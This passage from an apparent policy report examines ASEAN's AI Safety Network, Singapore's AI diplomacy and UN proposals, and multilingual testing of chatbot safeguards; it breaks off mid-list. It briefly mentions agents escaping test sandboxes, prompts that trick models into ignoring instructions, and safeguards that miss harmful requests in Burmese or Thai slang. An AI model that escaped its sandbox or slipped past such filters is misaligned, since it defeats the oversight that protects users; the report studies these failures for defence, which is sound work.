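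The problem should be smaller for requests to outsiders. If ASEAN asked frontier developers to warn every affected government promptly, members would not have to pass a law or hire an inspector, so even reluctant ones might accept a strict request. Some might still hold back for fear of annoying Washington or Beijing. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, said in September that countries with different regulatory approaches can still agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

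### Opt-outs, small groups and strong chairs

ASEAN already lets some members go first in economic matters. Its customs transit system, which lets traders move goods across several borders with less paperwork, had six members until Myanmar joined. ASEAN's leaders have asked officials to help Brunei and Indonesia take part too. Chua and colleagues suggest using this approach, known as the "ASEAN Minus X" formula, for AI safety if the whole bloc cannot agree. But even if AI safety counted as an economic matter, members would need consensus to use the formula, so a government that wants to block a safety text could also block the use of the formula.

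Two or three governments can avoid this difficulty by making their own agreement. The region's payment systems grew this way. By December 2025, ASEAN members had launched 29 links for QR payments and money transfers with one another and with outside partners. Malaysia and Singapore could likewise agree to exchange AI incident reports, and Thailand could join later.

However, the first members to join may not be the ones whose participation matters most. An exchange between Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand would help their regulators but leave out much of what happens in the scam compounds of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos.

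A determined chair can also get the whole bloc to act. Each chair lists economic projects, called Priority Economic Deliverables, that it wants members to complete during its year. The list gives officials a deadline, and the host government will be embarrassed if they miss it. Malaysia put an AI safety network on its list for 2025.

### Malaysia's proposal

Malaysia won approval for the project at the digital ministers' meeting in Bangkok in January 2025, its first month as ASEAN chair. Its Ministry of Digital then studied the project's feasibility and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). MyDIGITAL, an agency under the ministry, hosts the centre that did the work in collaboration with the World Economic Forum.

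The early plans for the network were ambitious. KRI expected it to support safety research, help make members' rules compatible, and give ASEAN a "unified voice" in global discussions. In mid-2025, Chua and colleagues called the proposal a good first step that needed more thought.

ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration that created the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy, describes the declaration's clauses in detail in *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The network is to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and help develop national and regional safeguards. It will assist the digital senior officials and the working group on AI, which keep their existing roles.

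According to CADE, the governments acknowledged risks including misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms, as well as members' uneven technical capacity. These concerns are closer to the broad sense of AI safety than to the narrow one. None of the functions CADE lists involves testing models or obtaining information from developers.

Participation is voluntary, and the declaration is not binding. The leaders also committed to respecting national sovereignty, so the network's staff could advise Vietnam on its AI law but not require changes to it. These terms probably made agreement easier. In the example above, a network with no obligations would sit at about 1, which every government could accept.

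The leaders told ministers to work out how the network would operate and find a "sustainable" way to fund it, but did not decide who would pay. They asked Malaysia to bring a formal proposal to the next digital ministers' meeting.

The declaration is more specific about outside participation, naming civil society, academia and industry as partners alongside ASEAN's own bodies and its dialogue partners. CADE takes this as a sign that civil society groups will contribute to the network's work rather than just observe it. That is possible, but groups that want to take part still need to know whether they can attend meetings, see drafts and submit evidence. A consumer group in Phnom Penh, unlike a technology company, probably cannot afford to keep someone in Kuala Lumpur to find out.

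### The planned office in Kuala Lumpur

Officials at first expected the network to start quickly. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, anticipated an initial rollout by early 2026, according to The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025). In December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) described the planned structure. A governing council of senior officials from the member states would set the direction, and a dedicated secretariat in Malaysia would run the network from early 2026, once the digital ministers had approved the details.

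The ministers met in Hanoi in January. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced afterwards that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the ministers had endorsed the declaration their leaders had adopted three months earlier, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). It is unclear from the report whether the ministers also approved Malaysia's detailed proposal, including the funding.

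On 18 July 2026 Kao told a meeting in Shanghai that ASEAN AI SAFE "will be formally established within this year". He also called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network. By early December there appeared to be no public announcement that ASEAN had established the network, and no published budget or staff numbers. ASEAN still had a few weeks to meet Kao's date, but it had clearly missed the original date of early 2026.

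Such delays are common for ASEAN's shared bodies. The leaders announced a regional centre for public health emergencies in 2020, and in May 2026 they still "looked forward to" its establishment. They were also still waiting for a centre to coordinate the response to smoke from forest fires, which a 2002 treaty had provided for. AI SAFE is not especially late by that standard, but frontier models improve much faster than ASEAN sets up shared bodies, so a network designed in 2025 may face different problems by the time it opens.

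A small secretariat wouldn't have to cost much. Suppose it employs ten people at $80,000 a year each and spends another $400,000 a year on meetings and training. If the eleven members shared the total of $1.2 million equally, as they do for the main Secretariat in Jakarta, each would pay about $109,000 a year. Even Laos could probably afford that. The office could keep a list of whom to call in each government when a company reports a dangerous flaw, and arrange for Thai regulators to train Cambodian ones.

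It could not do much testing of its own. Chua and colleagues put the funding for the centre that serves as Singapore's AI safety institute at $37 million, about thirty times the yearly budget in this example. If ASEAN wants a regional testing body, a rich member, outside donors or companies will have to pay for most of it, and the other members will want to know how much say the funder has over what the body tests.

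### The Philippine year

The Philippines took over as ASEAN chair in January 2026. Two years earlier, Martin Romualdez, then its House speaker, had promised to propose a regional legal framework for AI. By 2025 the government was using softer wording, committing itself to "a common regional framework for ethical and responsible Artificial Intelligence", according to a text from the Presidential Communications Office. Such a framework could equally be a law or another guide.

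Bernama's *Philippines To Promote Ethical AI Use As 2026 ASEAN Chair* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Dominic Xavier Imperial, a foreign ministry official, described a general aim of the Philippines' chairmanship as a region where people use AI "safely, ethically, responsibly, equitably, and sustainably".

The chair's main AI project focused on small firms. At the May summit in Cebu, leaders welcomed 19 Philippine economic priorities and looked forward to a declaration on using AI to help small businesses grow. They also welcomed a Philippine proposal for a hub that would offer these firms AI tools, training and advice, according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026).

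Members had good reason to like the idea. By ASEAN's count, small firms make up about 95 per cent of businesses in the region, and no government loses anything by helping them. A legal framework would have required the eleven members to agree on who must do what, and Romualdez, the framework's best-known supporter, had resigned as speaker before the Philippine year began. Leaders were also busy with the energy crisis. At the November summit in Manila, they discussed energy, food security and economic cooperation, according to Xinhua.

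The May statement covers AI in health care, education, the media, scientific computing and small firms. Leaders called several times for "responsible" use of AI, but in these passages they did not ask officials to work on testing models or reporting AI incidents. They also did not mention AI SAFE in their paragraphs on the digital economy. They were more specific about fraud, on which officials were developing a guide to anti-scam policies for governments and telecoms companies.

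They also welcomed ASEAN's first shared supercomputer, which researchers in every member state can use. Its calculating speed is 4.2 petaflops, roughly that of four to sixty of the H100 chips Nvidia introduced in 2022, depending on how ASEAN measured it. Frontier developers train their models on many thousands of newer chips, but a university team in Laos could use the supercomputer to test a small open model in Lao.

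The small-firms declaration was due for adoption in Manila in November. The summit produced more than a hundred documents, according to 菲律宾商报's *東盟峰會交出百多份成果文件* (2026), but it is unclear whether the declaration was one of them. AI governance came up in meetings with dialogue partners. Malaysia called for ASEAN and China to cooperate on safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026) reported that ASEAN and India promised to use AI responsibly in disaster management, including for early warnings.

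The Philippine project could still help with safety. Many small firms will buy AI products without anyone on staff who can assess them, and advisers at the hub could take these firms through the risk assessment in the ASEAN Guide. Whether they do depends on what the hub's managers think it is for. If the managers count only how many firms adopt AI, the advisers will have little reason to tell a firm that a product is unsafe.

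### What followed from the cyber norms

ASEAN has spoken as a bloc on a similar subject before. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. States should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, for example, and should cooperate to prosecute people who use computers for crime. In September 2018, ASEAN became the first regional organisation to endorse all eleven in principle, through a decision by its ministers.

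The members then spent years on training and practical cooperation. In October 2024 they launched a regional computer emergency response team in Singapore to share information about attacks. By May 2026 they also had a checklist to help each government put the norms into practice, two regional training centres that Singapore and Japan support, and a cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030. This work may well have made networks safer in countries such as Brunei.

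It is harder to say how much of this the endorsement caused. The centre that Japan supports opened in Bangkok the same month as the endorsement, so officials must have planned it earlier. Singapore wanted better cyber defences in the region anyway. The checklist is the most clearly linked to the endorsement, since it would have no purpose without the norms. But in May, leaders described the checklist as supporting "voluntary, non-binding norms", which members follow in line with their own priorities and needs.

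There is much less evidence that the norms have changed how states behave. Criminals built a scam industry in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos in the years after 2018, even though one of the eleven norms calls for cooperation against this kind of crime. ASEAN's members also appear never to have jointly accused a government of breaking the norms. They would need consensus on who was responsible, and some would be reluctant to name a major trading partner.

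The case suggests that a common position can be a useful start for work within the region if a member such as Singapore is willing to host and pay for it. The response team came six years after the endorsement. At a similar pace, AI SAFE would have a working service in about 2031.

ASEAN also had an easier task in 2018 than it would have now. The UN General Assembly had already called on all states to follow the eleven norms, so ASEAN's ministers could endorse a finished text without bargaining over each clause. Governments have no equivalent list for AI safety. If the UN dialogue or the International Network produced one, ASEAN could probably endorse it much faster than it could write its own.

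### AI Safety Asia's plan for the region

Chua and colleagues make the most detailed proposals for what ASEAN should do next, with four recommendations for the bloc to carry out between 2025 and 2028.

The first proposal is for members to make their rules interoperable instead of writing a single regional law. Officials would produce a playbook showing which national standards count as equivalent, and governments could opt in to firmer versions of ASEAN's voluntary principles when they are ready. This allows for the limits of consensus, since the playbook would be useful even if few governments opted in.

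Another recommendation is that ASEAN work with several outside partners, including the International Network and the safety bodies of China and India, so that it does not depend on any one of them.

The third recommendation is for formal cooperation, starting with a minimum standard for every member. This could include a national AI strategy, a set of guidelines and some policy on frontier systems, so a ministry would at least know what to do first. But these are mostly documents, and a government can publish a strategy without hiring anyone to carry it out. A better minimum might be one named official in each member state who receives incident warnings and can act on them the same day.

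As part of this cooperation, members would share data for safety research, such as logs of self-driving car accidents, wrong diagnoses by medical AI, and prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. This is one of the proposal's best ideas, because a small country has too few incidents of its own to learn much from. Members would need to protect patients' privacy and control who sees the prompts, since criminals could use them too.

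The fourth recommendation is a common position on frontier and catastrophic risks. Chua and colleagues accept that most governments in the region have more urgent problems. In a survey alongside their roundtables, close to 70 per cent of participants wanted governments to focus on societal risks rather than existential ones. Chua and colleagues therefore propose to "outsource" work on frontier and catastrophic risks to ASEAN, so that a regional team can monitor worst-case risks while national ministries concentrate on immediate concerns.

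That team would be a special taskforce called SAFER. It would watch for new dangers, run crisis exercises for officials, coordinate what members say abroad, and gather technical experts who could represent the region in standards bodies. Chua and colleagues suggest paying for it from existing Japanese and EU funds for ASEAN. They also suggest closing it or merging it with the working group on AI after a set period, unless members renew it by consensus.

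A regional team could read the technical reports once and send all eleven governments a two-page warning in plain language. This is attractive for a state like Timor-Leste, where probably nobody would follow the subject otherwise.

But handing catastrophic risk to ASEAN has problems. ASEAN can monitor a danger but has no police, hospitals or power companies to respond with. If an AI-assisted attack shut down the grid in Laos, Laotian engineers would have to restart it, and they would do better if their own ministry had prepared. The taskforce would also recruit its experts from a small pool, so Malaysia or Thailand might lose a specialist from its own ministry to the taskforce. And the renewal clause gives every member a veto, so one government could close the taskforce at the end of its first term.

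Chua and colleagues rated plans for catastrophic risk as important but only moderately urgent, and preparation for frontier AI as both important and urgent. This distinction blurred for cyberattacks in 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos, ministries had to prepare that year for a severe attack on a hospital network or a bank. A regional team would help them most by working on warnings about such attacks before turning to more remote scenarios.

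ASEAN may not need a new body, because AI SAFE could take on most of the taskforce's work if it had funding and its council of senior officials agreed. Two small offices would compete for the same donors and experts, and each would need its own consensus to get started.

### Singapore's plans for 2027

Chua and colleagues saw 2025 to 2027 as an unusual opportunity, because three governments active in AI diplomacy would chair ASEAN in turn. The first two chairs took up different projects, and AI SAFE received less attention after Malaysia's year ended. Whether ASEAN makes use of the opportunity now depends largely on the third chair.

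Singapore has chosen "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as the theme for its year, according to Xinhua. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, set out the AI agenda in Jakarta in June (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). The main priority is to help small firms, workers and governments use AI, which continues the Philippine project. Singapore will also invest in shared language models, governance toolkits and training, make it easier for companies to move data across borders, and try to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together.

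The toolkits are the part most directly related to safety. If a regulator in Manila and one in Hanoi test chatbots with the same software, they can compare results without first agreeing on a law. Each member can adopt a toolkit on its own, so the need for consensus is less of an obstacle than it is for a treaty.

Teo's agenda, as reported in June, does not include a common position on AI safety. But Singapore's ministers have since spoken a lot about incident reporting, and as chair Singapore can raise it with the other ten governments. It could ask them to back a joint request that frontier developers promptly warn every country affected by an incident, and present the request at the UN's second Global Dialogue in 2027. Cambodia would be a natural ally.

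The ministers' meeting in Brunei in January 2027 will give an early idea of how much Singapore intends to do through AI SAFE. If the network still has no budget by then, Singapore can help Malaysia find the money or put its effort into its own toolkits and institute, which already have staff.

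## Singapore as a go-between

As ASEAN chair in 2027, Singapore can present positions that all eleven members have agreed on. Most of its AI diplomacy so far has not needed their agreement, because Singapore acted in its own name and brought together people from rival countries. This is brokerage, which means gaining influence by connecting parties that do not deal easily with each other.

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai and a company in San Francisco each have a test that detects when an AI agent tries to escape its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it. Each would like to see the other's test, but neither wants to ask first. A third country can invite both to a meeting. The host also gains influence, because it chooses the other guests, sets the agenda and can help write any document that results.

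Singapore can act as a go-between as long as both sides accept its invitation. It does not need approval from Indonesia or Vietnam for the guest list of its own conference, and does not have to report back to them afterwards. It would need their authority only to speak on their behalf. When an ambassador reads out an ASEAN statement at the UN, for example, eleven governments have agreed to the position.

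### Tran's theory of swing states

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) explains why brokerage might work especially well for AI. Even developers cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and companies and governments have reasons to keep what they do know secret. Outsiders therefore rely on procedures they can check, such as audits and certificates. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about AI, a third country that both consider competent can gain influence by running these procedures. Tran uses the term "technological swing states" for such countries, which have technical skill and ties to both powers but cannot impose rules on anyone.

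Tran, of the London School of Economics, studies South Korea, India and Singapore. South Korea puts off choosing between the United States and China because its chip industry depends on both. India tries to reframe the debate, for example by putting development first. Singapore practises "selective alignment", working with the United States, China and the European Union on separate tasks without joining a bloc. Tran thinks this is easier for Singapore than for South Korea, since a country can revise a testing framework far more cheaply than it can move a chip factory.

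Tran's evidence is these three case studies. Tran uses network theory to describe each country's position but does not measure it, and acknowledges that the three governments may not have followed a deliberate strategy. The Singapore case shows a well-connected country with respected AI guidelines, but it includes no example of Washington accepting a Singaporean certificate for a Chinese model, or of Beijing accepting one for an American model.

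Tran also argues that Singapore's certificates and audits carry authority across Southeast Asia because so much of the region's data passes through Singapore's cables and data centres. This is doubtful, since a Thai bank can store its data in Singapore and still answer to a Thai regulator. A better test of the theory is whether Singapore has got rivals to cooperate, and the clearest example is a conference on AI safety research.

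### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The meeting led to a list of research priorities, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part.

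A committee of eight experts, five from North American institutions, two from Tsinghua and one from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, prepared a draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research plans, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the British institute. They sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times in response to comments. Singapore AISI's page on the project, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), appeared on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. Contributors took part as individuals, so the text does not bind any government or company.

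Tegmark and colleagues divide the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. Researchers might test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and decide what result should stop its release.
- **Development** covers building systems that are safe by design. Engineers specify how a system should behave, build it, and verify that it meets the specification.
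- **Control** covers what happens after release. Operators monitor a system and step in when it misbehaves, while other researchers track AI use more widely and help society adapt.

The committee limited the text to technical research and left out policy. This probably made agreement much easier, because an American and a Chinese researcher can both want better tests while disagreeing about who should regulate AI.

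### What rivals can afford to share

Tegmark and colleagues argue that companies and countries competing over AI would still want to share some research out of self-interest, and they call this research "areas of mutual interest". They compare these rivals to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards.

Suppose company A has a good test for agents that break out of a sandbox. Sharing it with a rival, B, would cut B's chance of a serious incident next year from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. An incident at B would cost A $200 million, because customers would lose trust in all AI agents, so sharing the test saves A $30 million on average. If the test also helps B release its product sooner and take $10 million of A's sales, A is still $20 million better off. But if the test reveals how A trains its models, and B can use this to take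 $50 million of A's sales, A is better off keeping the test secret.

Tegmark and colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate on some verification methods, risk management standards, and risk evaluations. Cooperation is harder on methods that make a model both safer and more useful. A company that finds a way to make its model follow instructions more reliably has a better product to sell, and so a strong reason not to tell its competitors.

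### The second meeting, in May 2026

Singapore held the exchange again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more Chinese participation. The steering committee grew from eight people to fourteen, and the number from Chinese organisations rose from two to five. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of the meeting, lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The 2025 list included nobody from a large Chinese company. The firms' joint participation in 2026 is good evidence that Singapore can act as a broker, since they compete fiercely and their governments distrust each other.

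However, neither list includes a US federal agency. Singapore has so far connected scientists and companies more successfully than it has connected the US and Chinese governments.

The second text adds a fourth research area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent that books hospital appointments can see the calendar but not patients' medical records. Under "interruptibility", staff can stop it partway through a task. For each principle, the report describes relevant rules or guidance from jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. This helps regulators in cities such as Manila who don't have time to read them all.

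*Strengthening global AI safety*, an assessment on the OECD's AI policy website, describes the first Consensus as a research roadmap and a common language for governments and developers. They could use it that way, but it is harder to show that either the first Consensus or the 2026 version led a funder or company to change its plans. The 2026 version states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, but Singapore cannot provide those incentives by hosting a conference.

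### An institute and a forum of small states

Singapore also has a safety institute that can work with its counterparts abroad. In May 2024 the government gave this role to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, instead of building a new institute.

Singapore takes part in the technical work of the International Network through its institute. Singapore co-leads the network's track on testing and evaluation, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, and has used this role to organise joint tests in ten languages. A co-leader can help decide what the other institutes test, which gives it more influence than membership alone would.

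At the UN, Singapore works through the Forum of Small States, an informal group it founded in 1992 that now has more than 100 members. Some members' representatives reach senior positions. In *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System*, a speech to the General Assembly, Balakrishnan (2023) congratulated the Assembly's new president on being from a fellow member state. In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI playbook for the group, which collects members' experience with AI policy. Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines are too populous to count as small states, so Singapore's most natural partners at the UN are often outside Southeast Asia.

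Singapore has its own reason to act as a go-between: a country of six million people has little chance of getting its way if the largest powers settle everything between themselves. *Singapore’s National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN on military AI, describes multilateral institutions and laws as "critical for the survival" of all states, and of small states in particular.

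### Singapore's proposal at the UN

In September 2025 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that AI "requires guardrails" (United Nations, 2025). He was much more specific in his general debate speech on 26 September 2026, when he called for new rules and, if necessary, new institutions (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

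Balakrishnan named three dangers: losing control of autonomous systems, criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. He considered it too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thought people everywhere should understand the rules as uniformly as they do traffic lights. He also wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money.

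He raised two ideas for putting this into practice. One was a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. In a framework convention, governments agree on general principles and a way to keep meeting, then negotiate the details. They did this for climate change in 1992 and adopted the Paris Agreement under that convention 23 years later.

The other was an international institution for AI, and Balakrishnan gave ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. ITU sets technical standards so that networks in different countries can connect. The IAEA also sets standards, but it sends inspectors to nuclear sites too. Balakrishnan spoke of an institution that would set common technical standards, which is closer to what ITU does. A government that would never let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories might still accept a common way to test a model.

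Balakrishnan told the Assembly that governments "must explore all options, including the idea" of a UN convention on AI. This was more cautious than the headlines, which said that Singapore had proposed one. The day before, at the Asia Society in New York, he had asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he saw the UN as a forum where countries of different sizes and technological abilities could take part. He cited the treaties on climate change and the law of the sea as products of difficult but necessary negotiations.

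Governments negotiated the climate convention in less than two years, but they took nine years to negotiate the law of the sea convention, which entered into force twelve years later. If an AI convention also took nine years, governments would finish negotiating it in about 2035.

### How other governments responded

Balakrishnan's speech was one of many on AI. The subject came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the general debate, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also called for a common international legal framework. The European Union and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for binding government oversight of frontier models.

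Three days before Balakrishnan spoke, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A convention without the United States would leave out the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, and Singapore has no obvious way to change the US government's position.

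The United States and China also made a narrow deal directly with each other on AI incidents. Balakrishnan welcomed their talks but acknowledged concerns that the resulting guardrails were limited. A direct deal is good for safety but reduces the need for a go-between. If the two countries exchange warnings directly, Singapore will have to offer something else, such as technical tests that both can use or a way for other countries to receive the warnings.

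### A smaller plan for evaluation and incident reports

Singapore's ministers have also argued for steps that need no treaty. On 24 September, Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state for digital development, spoke at a forum run by Business China, which promotes ties between Singapore and China. Lee reported that Tan wanted enough common ground "so that competition does not become recklessness".

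Tan wanted countries to measure the same things when they evaluate a model, especially its ability to assist cyberattacks or biological research, or to act on its own. Countries would then agree on which results call for extra safeguards. If a model proved able to break into a company network without help, for example, its developer might have to restrict who can use it and log what it does. Tan also wanted countries to share reports of serious failures and keep talking to each other when competition is intense.

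Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, had already compared AI to civil aviation, where layers of safeguards give people the confidence to fly (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). On 28 October, at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong turned the comparison into a proposal for an international pilot of AI incident reporting (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

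Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also see serious failures and near misses. Suppose an AI agent at a Singaporean hospital deletes a week of appointments, and staff restore them from a backup an hour later. No patient is harmed, and the hospital may have no duty to tell anyone, but a hospital in Oslo that uses the same agent would want to know.

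Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share. They would then test a secure way to exchange it, and consider a wider scheme once they knew what worked. Wong also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead the work on practical tools. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that expert-level talks would follow, with no timetable.

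The pilot needs only a few willing governments, so it is much more likely to happen than a convention. Its main weakness is that it is voluntary, so the developer could decline to help. The hospitals in Singapore and Oslo could then exchange reports for months without learning the cause of the problem.

### Whether Singapore's access helps its neighbours

Singapore's role sometimes reassures people who want Southeast Asia to have a say in AI safety governance. They reason that Singapore gets into meetings closed to its neighbours and raises concerns they share, and that the results reach them.

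Singapore has access to major AI companies. It hosted the closed meeting with Anthropic and OpenAI that Ng reported in October, which few other governments in the region could have done.

Singapore shares only some of its neighbours' concerns. Cambodia also wants incident reports, and most of the region would benefit from Balakrishnan's demand that every state have a stake. But Singapore is far richer than most of its neighbours and earns much of its income as a base for foreign companies. In his September speech, Tan compared Singapore's AI plans to its rise as a financial centre. He wanted technology companies to come to Singapore, work closely with demanding customers and test their products there.

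A government that wants to host AI developers has to consider which rules they will accept. Suppose ASEAN considered a rule that made developers pay part of the losses when scammers use their chatbots. Cambodia, which has few developers' offices to lose, might support it. Singapore would have to weigh the benefit to scam victims against the risk that developers would move staff elsewhere. It might still support the rule, but its neighbours cannot assume that it would.

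Singapore has no standing mandate to speak for other ASEAN states. ASEAN has no common position on the AI cooperation organisation China has proposed, so Singapore was considering its own invitation to join, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). When ASEAN does have a position, the chair usually presents it. In a UN disarmament debate in October 2025, for example, Malaysia spoke for ASEAN, and a Singaporean diplomat endorsed that statement before giving Singapore's own view (Lim, 2025, *Statement by Brandon Lim, First Secretary at the General Debate*).

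Singapore's ministers do not seem to claim to speak for Southeast Asia. At a Security Council debate on AI, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan introduced his country as "a tiny city state in the heart of Southeast Asia" (*Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, 2025). Others are more likely to treat Singapore as the region's voice, for example when summit organisers invite it and consider Southeast Asia covered.

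The best argument that Singapore's work helps its neighbours is that they have adopted so much of it. The ASEAN Guide and the Expanded Guide both draw heavily on Singaporean texts, and any member could have objected. A ministry in Vientiane, for example, got usable guidelines without having to write them.

There is less evidence that Singapore brings its neighbours' ideas to global discussions. Neither list of contributors to the Singapore Consensus includes a government body or university from another ASEAN state, though the 2026 list of more than 100 people includes one from AI Safety Asia. The 2026 text has headings for cyber misuse and child safety among its policy areas, but none for scams, the region's most distinctive AI problem.

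Singapore could fix this with little effort. It could reserve one place at the next exchange for each of the ten other ASEAN members, which would take up about a tenth of the seats. It could also ask them for comments before submitting a proposal to the UN. It would still be acting in its own name, but would know better what its neighbours want.

### What Malaysia, Indonesia or Vietnam could copy

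Much of what Singapore does costs less than it may seem. A government can make an existing university centre its safety institute, as Singapore did, and let it specialise in one subject. Malaysia could pay five researchers to test models in Malay for less than the $37 million behind Singapore's centre.

A conference is also affordable. Of the seven people listed as the secretariat for the 2026 exchange, four worked for Singapore's media and technology regulator and three for two non-governmental organisations, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI. If a host paid $3,000 each to bring in 100 guests, $200,000 for the venue and interpreters, and six months' salary for seven staff at $80,000 a year, the total would be $780,000, or about 2 per cent of the funding for Singapore's centre.

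Experienced negotiators take years to develop. Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* (2025) notes that Rena Lee, a Singaporean ambassador, presided over the talks on the High Seas Treaty. Burhan Gafoor, another ambassador, spent more than four years chairing a UN working group on cyber security that reached consensus among the major powers. A foreign ministry that moves its diplomats to a new subject every two or three years will struggle to produce such chairs.

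Singapore's reputation is the hardest thing for other Southeast Asian states to copy. American and Chinese companies already have offices there and know the officials. Another general conference on AI safety would also compete for the limited time of the same 100 experts. These states would do better to bring together people whom Singapore has not.

Vietnam's AI law requires companies to submit high-risk systems for assessment, and Vietnam could invite regulators from other countries to compare findings from such assessments. It has some experience as a host, since governments signed the UN's cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025. Indonesia, the only ASEAN member of the G20, could work with Brazil and India on what large developing countries want from frontier developers.

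Malaysia could address scams through the planned ASEAN AI SAFE office in Kuala Lumpur. AI companies, banks and police each see only part of a scam. They rarely meet, and a host could bring them together without a frontier laboratory or a large budget.

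## Testing AI models in Southeast Asian languages

Governments and universities can also try to influence developers by publishing test results, which requires neither a summit invitation nor the agreement of ten other ASEAN members. Southeast Asia has an advantage in testing because millions of its people can judge whether an answer in Thai or Burmese is safe, while a developer in San Francisco may employ hardly anyone who can. Since late 2024, researchers and officials have worked with speakers of the region's languages to test dozens of models and filters.

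### Why protections weaken outside English

A chatbot usually has two kinds of protection. Its developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. The company that runs the chatbot may also add a safeguard model, which labels each prompt as safe or harmful before it reaches the chatbot, or does the same for each answer before it reaches the user.

Both kinds depend on examples, most of which are in English. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and when they do, they use only a handful that have plenty of text. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so this is close to an admission by the developers themselves. A model's training data may include enough Burmese for it to answer a dangerous question but too few refusals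 in Burmese for it to learn to decline.

Researchers who lack examples in a local language often machine-translate English ones. This works badly for languages with little text online, such as Khmer and Lao. The translation may be wrong, or so stiff that it hardly resembles what a user would type. A safeguard trained on requests in stiff Thai can miss the same requests in slang.

Some harms are hard to spot without local knowledge, even in perfect English. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim. Google's ShieldGemma safeguard let it through, and the chatbot praised the country's "unity in faith". Most Indonesians are Muslim, but tens of millions are Christian, Hindu or Buddhist. A school that used this chatbot to write a lesson on national identity would leave out pupils of those faiths. The prompt contains nothing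 violent or obscene, so a filter that looks only for such content would miss it.

When a chatbot gives a harmful answer in Thai, it is often unclear which protection failed. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. The results can help the developer tell whether it needs to retrain the model or only repair the filter.

### Precision, recall and the defence success rate

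Suppose a safeguard screens 1,000 Thai prompts, of which 200 are harmful and 800 are safe. It blocks 120 of the harmful prompts and 30 of the safe ones. Researchers use four measures to score it:

- **Precision** is the share of blocked prompts that really are harmful. Here it is 120 out of 150, or 80 per cent.
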